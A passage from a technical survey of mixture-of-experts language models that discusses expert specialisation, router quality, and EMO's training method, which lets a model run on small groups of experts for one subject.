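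The modules in Wang and Lei's language models clearly specialised by source, but the models predicted text no better than versions with equally weighted modules, which had not specialised. Equal performance is therefore weak evidence about whether experts have specialised, and a researcher has to examine the experts themselves.

Replacing the router after training is a different test, because the experts have already adapted to the original router. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) switched to random routing in the early and middle layers of trained models. This harmed performance much less in a model with shared experts, which process every token, than in standard models. The shared experts apparently handle most of the processing in those layers, so the choice of other experts matters less.

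In the largest of these tests, *CIPHER-MoE* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, on optimisation problems. The model scored 88.9 on the NL4Opt benchmark when experts were assigned by position and 93.1 when it used its learned router. Assignment by position was also worse on the three other measures, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Under the learned router, 10% of the experts handled over 88% of the routing on a specialised dataset. That could mean that the model has experts for this subject, or that it has a "standing committee" of experts that handle most of the routing on any subject. Comparing the busiest experts on several unrelated datasets would distinguish the two.

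Learned routers also do not always choose the best experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the chosen experts with other sets of the same size in four models, including gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen3 model. For each set, it measured the probability that the model gave to the next token of a correct solution. The router chose well on tokens that the model predicted confidently. On the uncertain tokens that decide hard reasoning problems, its ranking of experts did not predict which would do best, although better sets existed. The paper attributes this to training, which evaluates only the experts that ran, so the router never learns how the others would have done. The same lack of exploration can lock a routing network into its early choices, but here it affects experts that are all in use.

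### Groups of experts that work alone

Standard models fail a stricter test of specialisation by subject, which is to keep only the experts for one subject and delete the others. In the baseline model in *EMO*, keeping the most relevant quarter of the experts for each subject lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 15. The full model scored 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the model with an eighth of its experts had lost most of its advantage over guessing.

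*EMO* forms usable groups by restricting each document to a pool of experts during training. Let p_t(i) be the router's probability for expert i on token t. For a document of T tokens, the router first averages these probabilities:

p̄(i) = (1/T) · Σ p_t(i)

The d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool. If d equals the number of experts that run per token, every token in the document uses the same experts. If d equals the total number of experts, the model is an ordinary mixture of experts. During training, d was drawn at random for each document, because a model trained with one pool size worked poorly with groups of any other size. The load also had to be balanced over many documents at once, because balancing over only a few conflicted with the pools and made training unstable.

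They trained the model on a trillion tokens. It has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active per token.

| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, standard model | Loss of accuracy, *EMO* |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| 12.5% | about 15 points | about 3 points |

*EMO* selected experts by running a few example questions through the model and keeping the experts with the highest average probabilities. Even a single prompt with worked examples was enough. Small groups of experts from the standard model still performed poorly with a better selection method, so the difference between the two models comes from training. In a comparison that used a shorter training run, the *EMO* groups also did as well as or better than models of the same size trained from scratch.

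Grouping *EMO*'s tokens by the experts they used produced clusters that matched subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews instead of parts of speech. The change is probably due to restricting each document to one pool of experts. Every document contains prepositions, so every pool must include experts that can process them, because a document can't use an expert outside its pool.

The full model lost little performance. It scored 0.4 points higher than the standard model on MMLU but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of tests, including 12.0% against 13.9% on grade-school mathematics. These models are weak by current standards, and it isn't clear whether the groups would work as well on harder tasks that combine several subjects.

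An earlier design, ModuleFormer, rewarded mutual information between tokens and experts. *EMO* reports that its attempted reproduction did no better than a standard model and deteriorated badly when fewer than 40% of the experts were kept. Mutual information can be high simply because each word has its own expert, so this objective may reward specialisation by word, which doesn't help a builder who wants to keep only the experts for one subject.

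Training one expert per labelled domain makes the experts separable by design, but they may still depend on each other. *Train Separately, Merge Together* combined five such experts and varied how many ran per token. Performance was almost as good with four experts as with all five, but dropped substantially with fewer, most of all in mathematics and code. The paper suggests splitting each domain expert into smaller ones so that the router can combine them more flexibly.

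*EMO* also reports an attempt to update one group separately. Fine-tuning a group of 32 experts and putting it back into the full model improved the full model, but not to the level of the fine-tuned group alone. The paper proposes disabling groups as well, for instance to keep adult content out of an application for children. For that, the other experts must be unable to do the group's job, which doesn't follow from the group working without them. The tests with deleted experts didn't measure whether the others could do it.
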